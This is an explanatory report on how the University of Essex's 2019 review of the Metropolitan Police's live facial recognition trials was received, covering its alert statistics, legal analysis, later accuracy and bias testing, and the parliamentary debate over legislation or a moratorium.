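# How the 2019 Essex report on the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition trials was received, and what it changed in UK policing policy

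## What the Essex report examined and what it found

Live facial recognition (LFR) is software that compares people's faces with a list of wanted faces as they pass a camera. The Metropolitan Police Service (the Met), London's main police force, first used it on the public at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016 and had run ten trials by February 2019. In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) assessed the last six trials. They could confirm few of the system's alerts as correct, and they thought a court might well hold the trials unlawful. Police and ministers still went ahead with LFR. Campaigners and some MPs wanted the police to stop using it until Parliament had passed legislation on it, while regulators and judges eventually allowed it on conditions.

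### How the trials worked

Each deployment began with a watchlist, the set of face images that police chose for that operation. Two cameras, fixed to poles or to the roof of a van, streamed video to a control room. Software there picked out each face, turned it into a digital signature and compared it with the watchlist, scoring each comparison for similarity between zero and one. If a score reached 0.55, the threshold the manufacturer recommended, the system sent an alert showing the live image beside the watchlist image. A lower threshold produces more alerts and more mistakes.

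Officers in the control room then judged whether the alert was credible enough to stop the person, a step known as adjudication. If they thought it was, they radioed a description to colleagues on the street, who looked for the person and asked for proof of identity or used a portable fingerprint scanner. According to the Met's documents, the system immediately discarded signatures that produced no alert and kept the rest for 30 days.

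The first four deployments were at two Notting Hill Carnivals, the 2017 Remembrance Sunday ceremony in Whitehall, and the docks at Hull, where the Met was helping Humberside Police. The next six were all in London: two at the Westfield shopping centre in Stratford in June and July 2018, two in Soho that December, and two in Romford in January and February 2019.

### Who carried out the study, and who paid for it

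Pete Fussey is a criminologist who studies surveillance, and Daragh Murray specialises in human rights law. Both worked at the University of Essex. Fussey watched the six deployments from start to finish, mainly from the control room, and attended the briefings before them and the debriefings after. Murray led the legal analysis, which drew on every document the Met supplied. They also interviewed officers, the civil liberties groups Liberty and Big Brother Watch, and the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversaw the government's code of practice for public cameras. The Met did not refuse any interview requests. It received a draft of the report and chose not to use its right of reply.

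Much of the press reported that the Met had commissioned the study, including Davies (2019), in *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*, for ABC News, and Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, for a police trade publication. Fussey and Murray described the study as independent and externally funded. The Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder of social science, funded it through an Essex project on human rights and big data, while the Met paid for the deployments.

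The press version has some basis, however. *Improving the oversight and regulation of advanced digital surveillance*, a later University of Essex case study on the influence of Fussey's research, states that the Met invited him to lead the review. The accounts are consistent if the Met asked for an outside study and gave access to its control rooms, and the research council paid. In that case, "commissioned" is misleading, though the police were not forced to accept the study.

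### From 46 alerts to eight confirmed matches

The system produced 46 alerts over the six deployments. Fussey and Murray set four aside: three came before the street teams were in place, and one was a repeat alert for a person whom officers had already stopped that day. Of the other 42, officers judged 16 not credible. They tried to stop someone on 26 occasions, lost four people in the crowd and completed 22 identity checks. Fourteen checks showed that the system had matched the wrong person, and eight confirmed the match. The log of individual alerts gives this breakdown:

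| Deployment | Watchlist size | Alerts | Eligible for analysis | Judged not credible | Lost in crowd | Checked: wrong | Checked: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 489 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 306 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
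| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 2,401 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 1,996 | 16 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | | 46 | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Eight of the 42 alerts (19 per cent) were confirmed as correct. Of the other 34, 14 were demonstrably wrong, and in 20 officers never checked who the person was. Some of those 20 were plainly mistakes (two of the Soho alerts paired people of different sexes), but others were harder to judge. The data therefore do not support the headline drawn from these figures, that the system was wrong 81 per cent of the time, or Davies's stronger claim that 81 per cent of the people flagged were innocent. For the same reason, Fussey and Murray wrote that matches were "verifiably correct" on eight occasions, and declined to give a false positive rate. They also left open the dispute over whether to measure errors as a share of alerts or of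 all the faces scanned.

The numbers are also small. Six of the eight correct matches came at Romford, where the Met's cameras were apparently better, but that is too few cases to establish a trend. The figures are stronger evidence about the officers' judgement. In all 22 cases that ended in an identity check, officers had compared the two images and found the match credible, and in 14 they were wrong. Fussey and Murray called human judgement of the alerts "extremely unreliable", yet the police relied on it as their safeguard against the software's mistakes.

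### Why the trials might fail in court

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds UK police through the Human Rights Act 1998, protects private life but allows interference with it on three conditions. Fussey and Murray argued that LFR interferes with the privacy of everyone who walks past, whether or not they are on the watchlist. The European Court of Human Rights has held that merely watching a street by camera does not interfere with private life, but that recording or processing the footage can, and LFR processes every face. Fussey and Murray accepted that the police had a legitimate aim in preventing crime, but doubted that the trials met the other two conditions.

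An interference must be "in accordance with the law", which means it needs a legal basis clear enough for people to foresee how the police will use the power and firm enough to prevent arbitrary use. No statute expressly authorised LFR. The Met set out its powers in a document called its legal mandate, which listed several sources of law. Most of them, such as the Data Protection Act 2018, regulate how the police use a technology but don't authorise them to use it. The others gave implicit authority at best: the general common law duties to keep order and catch offenders, and the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which provides for the surveillance camera code.

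Fussey and Murray doubted that this would be enough. In *Catt*, a case about a police database of protesters, the UK Supreme Court had said in 2015 that common law powers "do not authorise intrusive methods of obtaining information". The European Court later criticised the vague criteria behind the database. Clear published guidance might have helped, since the European Court had previously counted an online code of practice towards foreseeability. But the Met's web page on the trials seems to have gone up only in July 2018, after five of the ten deployments. The earliest legal mandate that Fussey and Murray obtained dated from the same month, and they could not tell whether an older version existed.

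The argument relies on how intrusive LFR is. Fussey and Murray acknowledged that some of the case law they cited concerned covert surveillance, whereas the Met used its cameras openly. They argued that the European Court in *Catt* had been willing to draw on covert surveillance cases where police powers were obscure and the technology was advancing. The Met itself had said that the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which governs covert surveillance, should guide its use of LFR.

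The interference must also be "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it answers a pressing social need and is proportionate to its aim. The Essex report found that the Met had barely attempted this analysis and had not effectively considered other ways to reach the same end. The watchlist criteria were also vague. "Wanted" could mean that a court had issued an arrest warrant, or only that the police suspected someone, and the Met's published assessment set no threshold for the seriousness of the offence. At Stratford, officers said the list was about violence and then added "other" offences or matters of "local interest". From December 2018 the Met narrowed the criterion to people wanted for violent offences. Even then, some officers said that entries came straight from a database of unfiltered crime reports, though colleagues disputed this.

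The Met's documents classed LFR as "non-intrusive". That was accurate under the definition in the 2000 Act, but Fussey and Murray thought the label had led the force to treat the technology as harmless. The Met's proportionality assessment gave little attention to passers-by who were not on the watchlist or to people the system matched wrongly. Officers in specialist units objected that the usual methods of tracing a wanted person are often highly intrusive too. Fussey and Murray replied that those methods do not process the face of everyone on a street, and that the police must justify each measure anyway.

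On both conditions, the Essex report concluded that it was "highly possible" that the trials would fail if someone challenged them in court. Davies restated this as "highly likely", which is stronger than anything in the report. The report's conclusion was a forecast based mostly on European case law, made while a challenge to South Wales Police's use of LFR was already before the courts.

### What happened on the street

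Officers were told in briefings that an alert alone never confirmed an identity, but they also heard in one that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". In practice, Fussey and Murray saw a "presumption to intervene". Officers accepted every alert they assessed at Stratford, and first rejected one midway through the first Soho deployment. Control room staff sometimes radioed a description while they were still assessing an alert, and the street team tried to make a stop every time. At the second Romford deployment, the policy was to intervene when those in the van disagreed.

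Handheld devices made this worse. At Romford, street officers received alerts at the same time as the control room, and their screens also showed weaker matches below the 0.55 threshold. The officers never rejected a control-room decision to stop someone, but they often overrode a decision not to. On the last day, they made the decisive choice in at least five stops. Two were correct and led to arrests, including one of a person the control room had dismissed. Three were wrong, including one in which five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. Fussey later developed the point with Davies and Innes, who had evaluated the South Wales trials. In *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, they argued that police discretion affects what the technology can do and is not independent of it.

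People who avoided the cameras also came under suspicion. A briefing at Stratford told officers that turning back was "not an indicator of suspicion", but then described it as a sign that LFR was disrupting crime. By the Soho deployments, officers were told to consider stopping anyone who seemed to avoid the cameras on purpose. Of the eight arrests at the first Romford deployment, two resulted from camera alerts and four from people avoiding the cameras. Another man who avoided the camera was fined £90 for a public order offence after a confrontation with officers. The surveillance camera code requires informed consent from the community, but consent means little if refusing it invites a stop. Refusing was also not always practical. The walking detour at Stratford took an extra 18 minutes, and on the first morning in Soho people reached the signs only after the cameras had scanned them.

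The watchlist included some people who should not have been on it. Officers compiled it by copying records from several databases that were updated at different speeds. The Soho list was nearly two weeks old when the Met used it, although the force had committed in its data protection assessment to reviewing the list no more than two days beforehand. One man identified there was on the list for serious violence. He told officers that the case was over, and a more recent record showed that he was wanted for malicious communications, a lesser offence, for which they arrested him. At Romford the system correctly identified a 15-year-old whose case had already ended. Both count among the eight correct matches, so even that figure overstates how often the system found someone the police had good reason to look for.

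Fussey and Murray traced several of these problems to a confusion between research and policing. The Met had a plan for measuring the software's technical performance, but the researchers found none for judging whether LFR was useful as a police tactic. A trial in Berlin had used volunteers for its watchlist, and it was unclear whether the Met had considered doing the same at the outset. According to briefings in Soho, violence clustered at weekends between 11pm and 4am, but the cameras ran on a Monday and a Tuesday from about 8am to 4pm. The Met chose those times because it wanted daylight performance data and did not want to redeploy stretched night teams just before Christmas. Those are sensible reasons for an experiment, but they weaken the claim that scanning the public at those times was necessary to fight violent crime.

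### What the authors left out

Fussey and Murray limited themselves to the Met's trials and said that they drew no conclusions about the legality or use of LFR by police in general. That distinction is hard to maintain, because their main legal objection, that no statute authorised LFR, applied equally to other forces, and in places they wrote of "police deployment of LFR technology" without confining the point to the trials. They offered no view on compliance with data protection law, in which they claimed no expertise. Because they joined after the fourth deployment, they could not examine the original decision to hold trials in detail. They reviewed published research on racial and gender bias in facial recognition but did not test the Met's system for it.

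In the report, Fussey and Murray asked for reform of the way the Met approaches new technology, and for leadership from national government. The report does not call for a halt to the trials anywhere. That call appeared in the University of Essex's press release announcing the study, *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019), which attributed to both authors a demand that live trials cease until the Met had addressed their concerns.

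## The police case for going ahead

The Met declined to comment on the draft but objected publicly once the press had the report in July 2019. Duncan Ball, a deputy assistant commissioner, challenged none of the report's counts but said the force was "extremely disappointed with the negative and unbalanced tone". In his full statement, published in The Register's *Metropolitan Police's facial recognition tech not only crap*, he said the Met had a legal basis for the trials, had taken legal advice throughout and would review its position after the South Wales judgment. He also said that its methods had developed during the trials, that the deployments had found wanted offenders, and that the public "would absolutely expect us to try innovative methods of crime fighting".

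The Home Office (2019) backed the trials in a statement the same day. It believed that a legal framework for LFR already existed, though it would not pre-empt the court. It was also reviewing how to simplify and extend oversight. Ken Marsh, who chaired the Met's staff association, wanted LFR running in London around the clock and thought that China had got facial recognition "absolutely correct", according to Biometric Update's *Stakeholders split on London police use of public facial recognition*.

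The police case is stronger than Ball made it sound in a few sentences. Officers already go on patrol with descriptions of people to look out for, and LFR helps them do that in a crowd. It did find people on the watchlist. Officers act on an alert only if they find it credible, and a stop should end quickly if the person is someone else. The police leave alone almost everyone who walks past. Lindsey Chiswick, a Met director, made that last point in Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*, adding that the system immediately deletes the face of anyone who is not wanted.

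The Essex report also supports Ball's claim that the Met learned as it went. Fussey and Murray recorded that the force kept a log of lessons, fixed faults in the handheld devices and brought in better cameras, and that officers became slightly more willing to reject alerts.

Ball's argument about the public was weaker. Fussey and Murray cited a survey of 1,092 people for the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent advisory body, in which 57 per cent of respondents, but fewer than half of those under 40, found police use of LFR acceptable. Chiswick still says that most people support it, while Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reports polling in which most Londoners raised concerns. Both may be right, since people can support a police tactic and still worry about mistakes or racial bias.

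### One set of alerts, several error rates

Much of the press coverage centred on the 81 per cent figure. Thompson took it to mean that the system "regularly misidentified people who were then wrongly stopped". But officers never checked 20 of the 34 alerts behind that figure, and Fussey and Murray had warned in a footnote against reading "verifiably correct" as "correct".

The same trials produced several other rates, each of which answers a different question:

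| Rate | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 34 of 42 alerts | How many alerts did the police fail to confirm as correct? |
| 63.6% | 14 of 22 identity checks | When officers believed an alert and checked the person, how often was it the wrong person? |
| 38.1% | 16 of 42 alerts | How many alerts did officers reject? |
| 33.3% | 14 of 42 alerts | How many alerts did an identity check prove wrong? |
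| About 0.1% | False alerts out of all faces scanned | How likely was a passer-by to set off a false alert? |

The share of alerts that were wrong is therefore between 33 and 81 per cent. It is probably towards the top of that range, because officers judged 16 of the 20 unchecked alerts unconvincing.

The 38.1 per cent figure uses the method from the academic evaluation of the South Wales trials, which counted an alert as false if the operator judged it to be wrong. The method has a clear weakness in London, where it would count 14 mistaken alerts as correct because officers believed them.

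The Met preferred the last rate, about 0.1 per cent. The Home Office's *Fact sheet on live facial recognition used by police* (September 2019) used the same measure, putting false alerts at no more than one in 1,000 faces. This rate is useful to someone deciding whether to walk past the cameras, but of little use to an officer deciding whether to believe an alert, because the chance that an alert is correct also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd.

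Suppose the software recognises 70 per cent of the people on the watchlist and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other people. If 10,000 people pass, it produces about ten false alerts. If 20 of them are on the watchlist, it also finds about 14 of those, and 42 per cent of its alerts are wrong. If only two are on the watchlist, it finds one or two, and nearly 90 per cent are wrong. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so a high share of wrong alerts can mean that the police are scanning where few people on the watchlist pass, which matters for whether scanning the crowd was proportionate.

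### From trials to routine use

The Met ran its own evaluation alongside the Essex study, working from the same statistics but concentrating on the software. For each deployment the force kept a second, "blue" watchlist of police officers, technical staff and others involved in the trials. The evaluators could have these people walk past the cameras and see how often the system missed them, which Fussey and Murray could not tell from their counts of alerts.

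In January 2020 the Met announced that it would begin using LFR operationally. By then the High Court had ruled in favour of South Wales Police, and the ICO had accepted that carefully targeted use might be lawful. According to *MPS announces operational use of live facial recognition* (Thompson, 2020), the force claimed that the system identified 70 per cent of the watchlisted people whom the cameras captured, and that one person in 1,000 set off a false alert. The Home Office had been advertising a detection rate of "up to" 90 per cent. Assistant Commissioner Nick Ephgrave called the technology "tried-and-tested" and said that the police had a duty to use it, including to find missing children and vulnerable adults.

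The first operational deployment, outside Stratford station that February, produced no alerts. The Met described the public's response as "overwhelmingly positive". The second was at Oxford Circus on 27 February. According to The Independent's *Facial recognition technology scans 13,200 people in London*, the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and the system sent eight alerts, seven of them wrong. Officers questioned five innocent people and made one arrest. The number of false alerts was consistent with the Met's figure of one per 1,000 faces, but they made up 87.5 per cent of all alerts.

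Two years later the numbers looked much better. Computer Weekly's *Met police deploy facial-recognition technology in Oxford Circus* reports that the force counted one false alert out of 11 on 28 January 2022, when the cameras scanned 12,120 people. Officers stopped seven people and arrested four. Unless some of the 11 were repeat alerts, the Met must have counted at least three as correct without stopping the person flagged. Big Brother Watch has complained about this practice after observing deployments.

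The campaign group's own total is also a poor measure of the system that the police were using by 2023. The group counted 150 false matches out of 175 between 2016 and May 2023, or 86 per cent. But the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, where the Met used an older algorithm, accounted for 96 alerts.

### What the Met changed, and what it did not

The clearest change is that the Met now publishes far more about how it uses live facial recognition (LFR). Fussey and Murray had criticised the lack of clear public guidance as part of the Essex report's legal objection. The force now posts its governing documents on its *Live Facial Recognition* web page. Kaya Comer-Schwartz, London's deputy mayor for policing and crime, wrote in April 2026 that the published policy sets out how officers decide on and authorise a deployment. After each deployment, the Met releases the location and the numbers of alerts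 and arrests.

The other part was that no statute expressly authorised it. A force cannot fix that by publishing a policy, and Parliament had still passed no dedicated law by 2025, when Vickers surveyed the question in *MPs Urge Restrictions On Police Using Live Facial Recognition*. The College of Policing, the police's professional body, gave officers the most direct instructions.

Watchlists changed less than the launch announcement suggested. The Met said that it would build a new list for each deployment, limit it to 2,500 people and destroy it afterwards. Within weeks of the announcement, the list at Oxford Circus held almost 7,300. The criteria may even have loosened. Parikiaki's *London Policing Ethics Panel final report on the Met's trial* (2019) carried a statement from the force that its final trial watchlists contained only people wanted for violence-related offences. The operational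 lists would "predominantly" contain people suspected of serious violence, gun and knife crime or child sexual exploitation. That wording allows other offences and still covers people who are only suspects. In 2026 Comer-Schwartz's office was asking the government to set an agreed "serious harm" threshold for intrusive tools.

The Met also revised its impact assessments, though not always carefully. Thompson (2020), in *MPS called up on false claim of LFR support*, reports that the force's equality assessment listed Paul Wiles, the Biometrics Commissioner, as having "supported the concept of LFR". Wiles objected that he had consistently wanted Parliament to decide, and the force corrected the entry. It had also gone ahead without replies from several of the groups it consulted, including the black and Sikh police associations. The ICO was more satisfied on data protection, saying in Computer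 Weekly's *Met Police to launch facial recognition operationally* that the Met had built its advice into the plans and would review each deployment.

How officers treat alerts shows less sign of change. The Met still relies on their judgement as the main safeguard. At Oxford Circus, officers questioned people after five of the seven false alerts. In February 2024 they stopped Shaun Thompson outside London Bridge station because the system had wrongly matched him to a wanted man. He refused to give fingerprints, and officers let him go after about 30 minutes, once he had shown them a photo of his passport.

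### What the National Physical Laboratory tested

The best evidence that the software improved comes from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, which tested it for the Met and South Wales Police with Home Office funding. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) describes how volunteers walked repeatedly past the cameras at five live deployments in summer 2022, four in London and one in Cardiff. Staff logged about 4,000 passes by scanning a barcode on each volunteer's badge. Mansfield then replayed the footage against a list of 178,000 faces, with and without the volunteers' own pictures. The list was this large because mistakes would have been too rare to study on one of normal size.

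At the manufacturer's default threshold of 0.6, the system recognised volunteers on the watchlist 89 per cent of the time. When volunteers were not on it, 0.3 per cent of passes produced a false alert. Mansfield calculated that with a watchlist of 10,000, the false alert rate would fall to 0.017 per cent, or about one in 6,000. For an earlier version of the software, he cited a recognition rate of 72 per cent and a false alert rate of one in 1,000, close to what the Met had claimed in 2020.

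At a threshold of 0.64 there were no false alerts, but recognition fell to 79 per cent. At 0.56 recognition rose to 94 per cent, but the system wrongly matched 33 volunteers. Of these, 22 were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29 per cent of the passes, a statistically significant imbalance. The trials that Fussey and Murray watched ran at 0.55, which is a reason to doubt that they were free of racial bias, although scores from different versions of the software may not be comparable. The Essex report did not test for racial bias. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that Mansfield told MPs he did not believe the police used such low thresholds, but no law prevents them from doing so.

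The dispute since then has been about the higher settings. At a setting of 0.6, Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance, and the police website Science & Technology in Policing claims only that demographic differences are not significant at some settings (*Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, 2023). The Met went further and presented the system as free of bias. In August 2025 Fussey told the Guardian that the facts in the NPL report did not support this claim. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* quotes him as saying that the Met's conclusions rested on "just seven false matches", a weak basis for claims about a system that had scanned millions of Londoners.

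Fussey was right on the main point, though seven was the number of people wrongly matched, and there were 12 false alerts. Four of the seven people were Asian, three were Black and none was white, although white volunteers made up 45 per cent of the passes. If errors were equally likely for everyone, a group of seven would include no white people only about 1.5 per cent of the time (0.55 to the power of seven). That figure overstates the evidence, because the comparison was chosen after seeing the result. Mansfield's own test found no significant difference, though with so few cases it could easily have missed a real one. He also estimated that a typical Met watchlist at a threshold of 0.6 would produce about one false alert in 4,300 to 4,700 passes for Black men, Black women and Asian men, and fewer than one in 10,000 for white men and women.

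Fussey also said that the study had not assessed false matches at 0.64, the setting the Met now uses. Mansfield did test that setting but found no false matches to compare. The Met's best answer is Mansfield's argument that uneven errors make little practical difference if errors are rare enough. The force said that in 2024 only one in more than 33,000 "potential matches" proved inaccurate. It must have meant faces scanned, since it had made only about 1,000 arrests with LFR since the start of that year.

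Mansfield tested the software without officers judging its alerts, so his results do not address the Essex report's criticism of that step. In March 2026 NPL published a test of another supplier's system. Science & Technology in Policing's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* states that this test used the same method and data as Mansfield's.

### From vans to lamp posts

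The Met now uses LFR on a much larger scale than in the trials. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. In October 2025 the force began a pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras on lamp posts and other street fixtures instead of vans. Officers watched the feeds remotely while colleagues waited nearby. Over six months and 24 operations, the cameras scanned about 470,000 people and the police made 173 arrests. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports one false alert and no wrongful arrests.

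If each arrest followed a correct alert, fewer than one alert in 170 was false. The Met's record had therefore improved greatly, even on the measure its critics prefer. By contrast, Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that British Transport Police cameras at London stations scanned over 330,000 faces and produced a single alert, which was wrong.

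| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Share of alerts | Share of faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 7 | 87.5% | 0.081% |
| Oxford Circus, January 2022 | 12,120 | 1 | 9% | 0.008% |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | under 0.6% | 0.0002% |
| London stations (British Transport Police) | 330,000 | 1 | 100% | 0.0003% |

The benefits are harder to measure. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent during the pilot. The Met had chosen Croydon partly because its crime rate was high, and an unusually high rate often falls anyway. The arrests are firmer evidence that LFR finds wanted people, though those arrested included people wanted for burglary or recall to prison as well as for violent and sexual offences.

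In June 2026 the Met said it would put static cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of the year. Its commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, argued that policing would fail if it could not use technology to keep pace with criminals (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). In October Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reported plans for permanent cameras on Oxford Street from December. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) says the central London scheme would involve dozens of cameras scanning hundreds of thousands of faces a day. At 300,000 faces a day, the Met's 2024 error rate would produce about nine false alerts daily, and the Croydon rate would produce about two every three days.

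## The case for stopping until Parliament legislates

People in Britain do not generally have to identify themselves to the police unless an officer suspects them of something, but LFR checks everyone who walks past. Many of the campaigners and MPs who wanted the police to stop thought this was too large a change for forces to make on their own authority, however accurate the software became. In its response to a Home Office consultation, Big Brother Watch (2026) said the police were relying on general common law powers, limited only by data protection, human rights and equality laws that were not written with facial recognition in mind. It argued that the rules should come from an Act of Parliament, which MPs and peers would have to debate in public.

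The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 has rules for DNA and fingerprints, the usual comparison, but not for faces. One reply is that those rules mainly govern how long the police may keep samples, whereas LFR immediately deletes the face of anyone who is not on the watchlist. That addresses the concern about passers-by but not the one about watchlists, which the police compile partly from custody photographs. In 2012 the High Court ruled that keeping innocent people's photographs indefinitely was unlawful. The police were still doing it seven years later, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The work of the Biometrics Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator* (2019).

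Critics also objected to trying the technology on the public first and legislating afterwards. Big Brother Watch argued that forces bring in new tools as pilots and then keep them, and gave the fixed cameras in Croydon as an example. Paul Wiles, then the Biometrics Commissioner, told the committee in March 2019 that most of the police service wanted a proper legal framework, because otherwise each new technology would face a legal challenge. He added that it was hard to evaluate a technology without knowing what rules would eventually apply to it.

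Parliament needs evidence to legislate well, and trials supply it. In general, that is a fair argument for holding trials before legislating, but it is weaker for the Met's trials because Fussey and Murray found no plan for judging whether LFR was useful as a police tactic.

### A ban or a pause

Some critics wanted the police to give up LFR for good, and others wanted them to wait for a law. On 3 July 2019 Big Brother Watch (2019) responded to the Essex report by calling LFR "inaccurate, lawless", and its director, Silkie Carlo, said it had "no place in Britain". "Lawless" went further than the report, which had said only that it was "highly possible" that a court would find against the Met. The group was already suing the Met, so the report gave it new evidence for a position it already held.

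Big Brother Watch's position has changed little since. In its 2026 consultation response, it wanted Parliament to prohibit LFR explicitly, because indiscriminate surveillance "can never be a proportionate interference with human rights". Failing that, it wanted Parliament at least to match the European Union's AI Act, which bans live biometric identification with some exceptions. When the consultation opened in December 2025, the group said the government should, as a minimum, stop the police's widespread use of facial recognition until the consultation had a result.

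Liberty, which acted for Ed Bridges, the Cardiff resident who challenged South Wales Police in court, is closer to the European model. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposed a default ban, with exceptions for a short list of purposes written into the law. The police would have to show a serious need, and an independent body would have to approve the use. Liberty's main argument was that "necessity is not the same thing as utility". LFR may well help to catch offenders, but the police would still have to show that other methods would not do. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* also called for broad prohibitions that allowed exceptional uses at most and covered private companies.

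LFR software has improved a great deal since 2019, which answers complaints about errors but not the objection that Parliament should have decided first. A new law would not satisfy someone who objects to scanning crowds at all, because it could allow the practice. In 2019 Areeq Chowdhury of the think tank Future Advocacy told BBC News, in *MPs call for halt to police's use of live facial recognition*, that bias and accuracy were "a distraction" from whether people wanted the technology at all, and that the country should discuss this before the police deployed it any further.

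Fussey and Murray called for a pause only until the Met had dealt with their concerns, which the force might have done without a new statute. They made this call only in the university's press release. They seem to have gone further since then, as the Brunel University academic Gikay (2026) lists a 2025 work of theirs among proposals for a moratorium.

### The committee's call in July 2019

On 18 July 2019, about two weeks after the Essex report became public, the Science and Technology Committee called on the government to impose a moratorium on the use of facial recognition, with no further trials until there was a legislative framework, guidance on how to run trials, and a system of oversight and evaluation. It also said trials should be "of a scientific standard". The committee had members from four parties and was chaired by the Liberal Democrat Norman Lamb.

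The committee's report followed soon after the Essex report but did not mention it. Neither the researchers nor their university submitted evidence, and the only hearing was on 19 March, more than three months before the Essex report came out. The committee did have time to add new material, because it cited a BBC story of 5 July about a cyber attack on a forensics company. Members may have read about the Essex findings in the press, and their reference to "growing evidence from respected, independent bodies" would fit the study. But the bodies they named were the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group (which advises the Home Office), the London Policing Ethics Panel, and the commissioners for biometrics, surveillance cameras and information.

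The committee presented its call partly as a repeat of its 2018 recommendation, but the earlier one was milder. Computer Weekly quotes the committee as saying then that the police should not generally deploy the technology "beyond the current pilots" until concerns about effectiveness and bias had been resolved. By 2019 the committee wanted the pilots to stop as well.

The committee's call to stop also went further than its named advisers had in the passages it cited. The ethics group had recommended that, until Parliament legislated, police trials should meet the usual standards for experiments. The London panel had proposed conditions for using LFR, and Wiles wanted more rigorous trials. The committee therefore seems to have either decided to call for a stop itself or taken the idea from campaigners such as Big Brother Watch, which had sent it evidence. The Essex press release contained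 a similar demand, but nothing in the committee's report shows that its members were following it.

Ministers differed. In March the Home Office minister Baroness Williams had told the committee that she was "not personally concerned about whether it is lawful". The week before the committee reported, the home secretary, Sajid Javid, backed the trials but accepted that longer-term use would need legislation, according to BBC News. The National Police Chiefs' Council said that any wider rollout must depend on evidence that LFR worked, with enough safeguards and oversight.

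The government took 20 months to reply to the committee, and by then the Met had been using LFR operationally for about a year. An MP called this "an unconscionably long time" to reply in a later debate, which the website Parallel Parliament republished as *Biometrics Commissioner and Forensic Science Regulator Debate* (2022).

### Where ministers and MPs mentioned the study

The clearest reference to the Essex study by a minister came before it was published. On 11 June 2019 Nick Hurd, then the policing minister, answered a written question that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2019). He wrote that Essex University would "shortly be publishing" its review and that the Met would then consider its next steps. Mentions from June 2019 are poor evidence of the report's impact, because the people who made them had yet to see it in print, but Hurd's answer does show that the government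 expected the review to matter. He also wrote that both forces had "commissioned" their evaluations, a misleading account of the Essex study that the press gave too.

The report came up in the Commons on 27 January 2020, days after the Met announced that it would start using LFR operationally. Parallel Parliament's *Kit Malthouse debates involving the Home Office during the 2019 Parliament* (2020) records the exchange. Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, had obtained an urgent question, which requires a minister to answer the same day. She cited "an independent review" of the Met's trial from the previous July, without naming Essex, and called its conclusions damning. She asked the policing minister, Kit Malthouse, whether he agreed that the legal basis was "questionable at best".

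Malthouse assumed she meant a statement by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. He replied that the ICO was now broadly encouraged by the Met's changes, though still concerned about the legal basis. Neither he nor Olney mentioned the Essex report again, so the minister never responded to its findings.

### The government's answer in January 2020

Labour's Daniel Zeichner suggested that Britain should follow the European Union and pause while it worked out how to proceed. Malthouse refused, citing the High Court's finding in the South Wales case that common law powers, data protection and human rights law, and the surveillance camera code already provided an adequate legal framework. He told Zeichner that anyone who said otherwise was disagreeing with the court.

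He also denied that LFR was as new as its critics claimed, comparing the software to a wanted poster or to a "spotter" who watches for known troublemakers at a football match. He added that the Met would publish the results of each deployment and that the London Assembly, which scrutinises the mayor, could examine them.

The comparison with a spotter is limited because a spotter can remember only so many faces and does not measure those of everyone else in the crowd. Malthouse partly conceded this, telling MPs that if a machine did the looking, "more circumspection and democratic control are required". Supporters of a moratorium would have agreed, and asked why police should use the technology before that control was in place.

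Malthouse's evidence was also thin. For accuracy he used figures from South Wales, which gave a one in 4,500 chance of a false alert and a better than 80 per cent chance that an alert was correct. That month the Met itself claimed one false alert per 1,000 people, more than four times the South Wales rate. Olney said that 93 per cent of the Met's supposed matches over four years had been wrong, and no one explained to the House how that related to Malthouse's very different figure. When the Scottish National Party's Joanna Cherry asked for evidence that LFR reduced crime, Malthouse described a rock concert where merely advertising the cameras had supposedly stopped the pickpockets, but he could not remember which force had told him about it.

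Despite his refusal, he reminded MPs that the Conservatives had promised in their 2019 manifesto to let the police use new technology within "a strict legal framework". He said ministers would consider over the coming months what form that framework should take.

In the Lords the same day, Labour's Lord Kennedy asked Baroness Williams to confirm that the police would not use LFR until legislation had passed. She said the government saw no need for further legislation "at this point", according to Parallel Parliament (2020). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, wanted a moratorium as a first step. He also promoted his own bill, which was due for its first reading the following week, and Williams wished it well.

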